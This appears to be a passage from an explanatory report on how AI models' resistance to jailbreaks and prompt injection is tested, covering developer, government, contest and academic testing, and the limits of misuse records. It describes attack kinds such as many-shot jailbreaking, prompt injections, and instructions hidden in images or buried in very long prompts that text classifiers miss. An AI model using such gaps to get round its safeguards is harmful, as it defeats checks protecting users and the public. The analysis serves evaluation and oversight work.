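Developers give some outsiders access to a model before releasing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Frontier Design among those that tested the model. Anthropic also extended its own alignment tests to longer tasks and to situations based on real incidents. Alignment tests mainly examine whether a model stays within the limits it has been given, so good results don't show that it would refuse a harmful request in a long prompt.

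Government testers have examined safeguards more directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic argues that such specialists complement public bounty programmes, which attract many people with different ideas, by finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. This is plausible, but it is the company's account of tests on its own products.

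Public contests can also supply attacks for later tests. Gray Swan, a company that organises such contests, selected 1,810 attacks from competitions held in the first months of 2026 and ran them against OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If all the scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 2% and 0.6% per attempt.

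These attacks were prompt injections, so the results are weak evidence about whether Astra would refuse a harmful request from its own user. The contestants wrote the attacks months before Astra's release, so they couldn't adapt them to it. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had its safeguards enabled, so part of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model, unless GPT-5.6 Sol had equivalent ones.

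Academic experiments such as Azulay's and Fu's are narrower than these programmes but provide better evidence about particular kinds of input. Both groups compared the new kind of input with a simpler version of the same request, which a developer would also have to do to show that its refusals carry over to the new kind. However, academics usually test models after release, and the company has often replaced those models by the time the academics publish.

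### Misuse outside tests

Tests show what an attacker could do, but not how often people have used long prompts or images to get harmful help, and public lists of AI incidents are only a partial guide to that. The summary of one entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), describes Anthropic's research and mentions no attack by anyone else. The summary, which the site labels as AI-generated, also names Google DeepMind's models among those affected, although Anthropic's study left out Google's models. Counting entries like this one as misuse would overstate how often misuse happens.

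Companies know more than outside testers because they can search their own records. OpenAI builds some of its hardest tests from real conversations in which its models responded badly, so it has evidence of failures in deployment. But it chose those conversations because they were difficult, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many harmful requests succeed each day, or how many of those involve an image or a very long prompt.

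Many failures probably go unrecorded. A person who gets useful help with a crime has no reason to report it, and a company can count only the cases it detects. If a company detects 20 of 100 cases of misuse one year and improves its detection to find 40 of 100 the next, the recorded number doubles even though the amount of misuse is the same.

Image jailbreaks may be especially easy to miss. In 2023 OpenAI noted that its text-based methods for finding jailbreaks don't work when the instructions are inside a picture, so it has to rely on the model's own ability to interpret images. Long prompts can be searched as text, but a short harmful passage in a book-length prompt is hard for a classifier to find. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had misused a model in either way.
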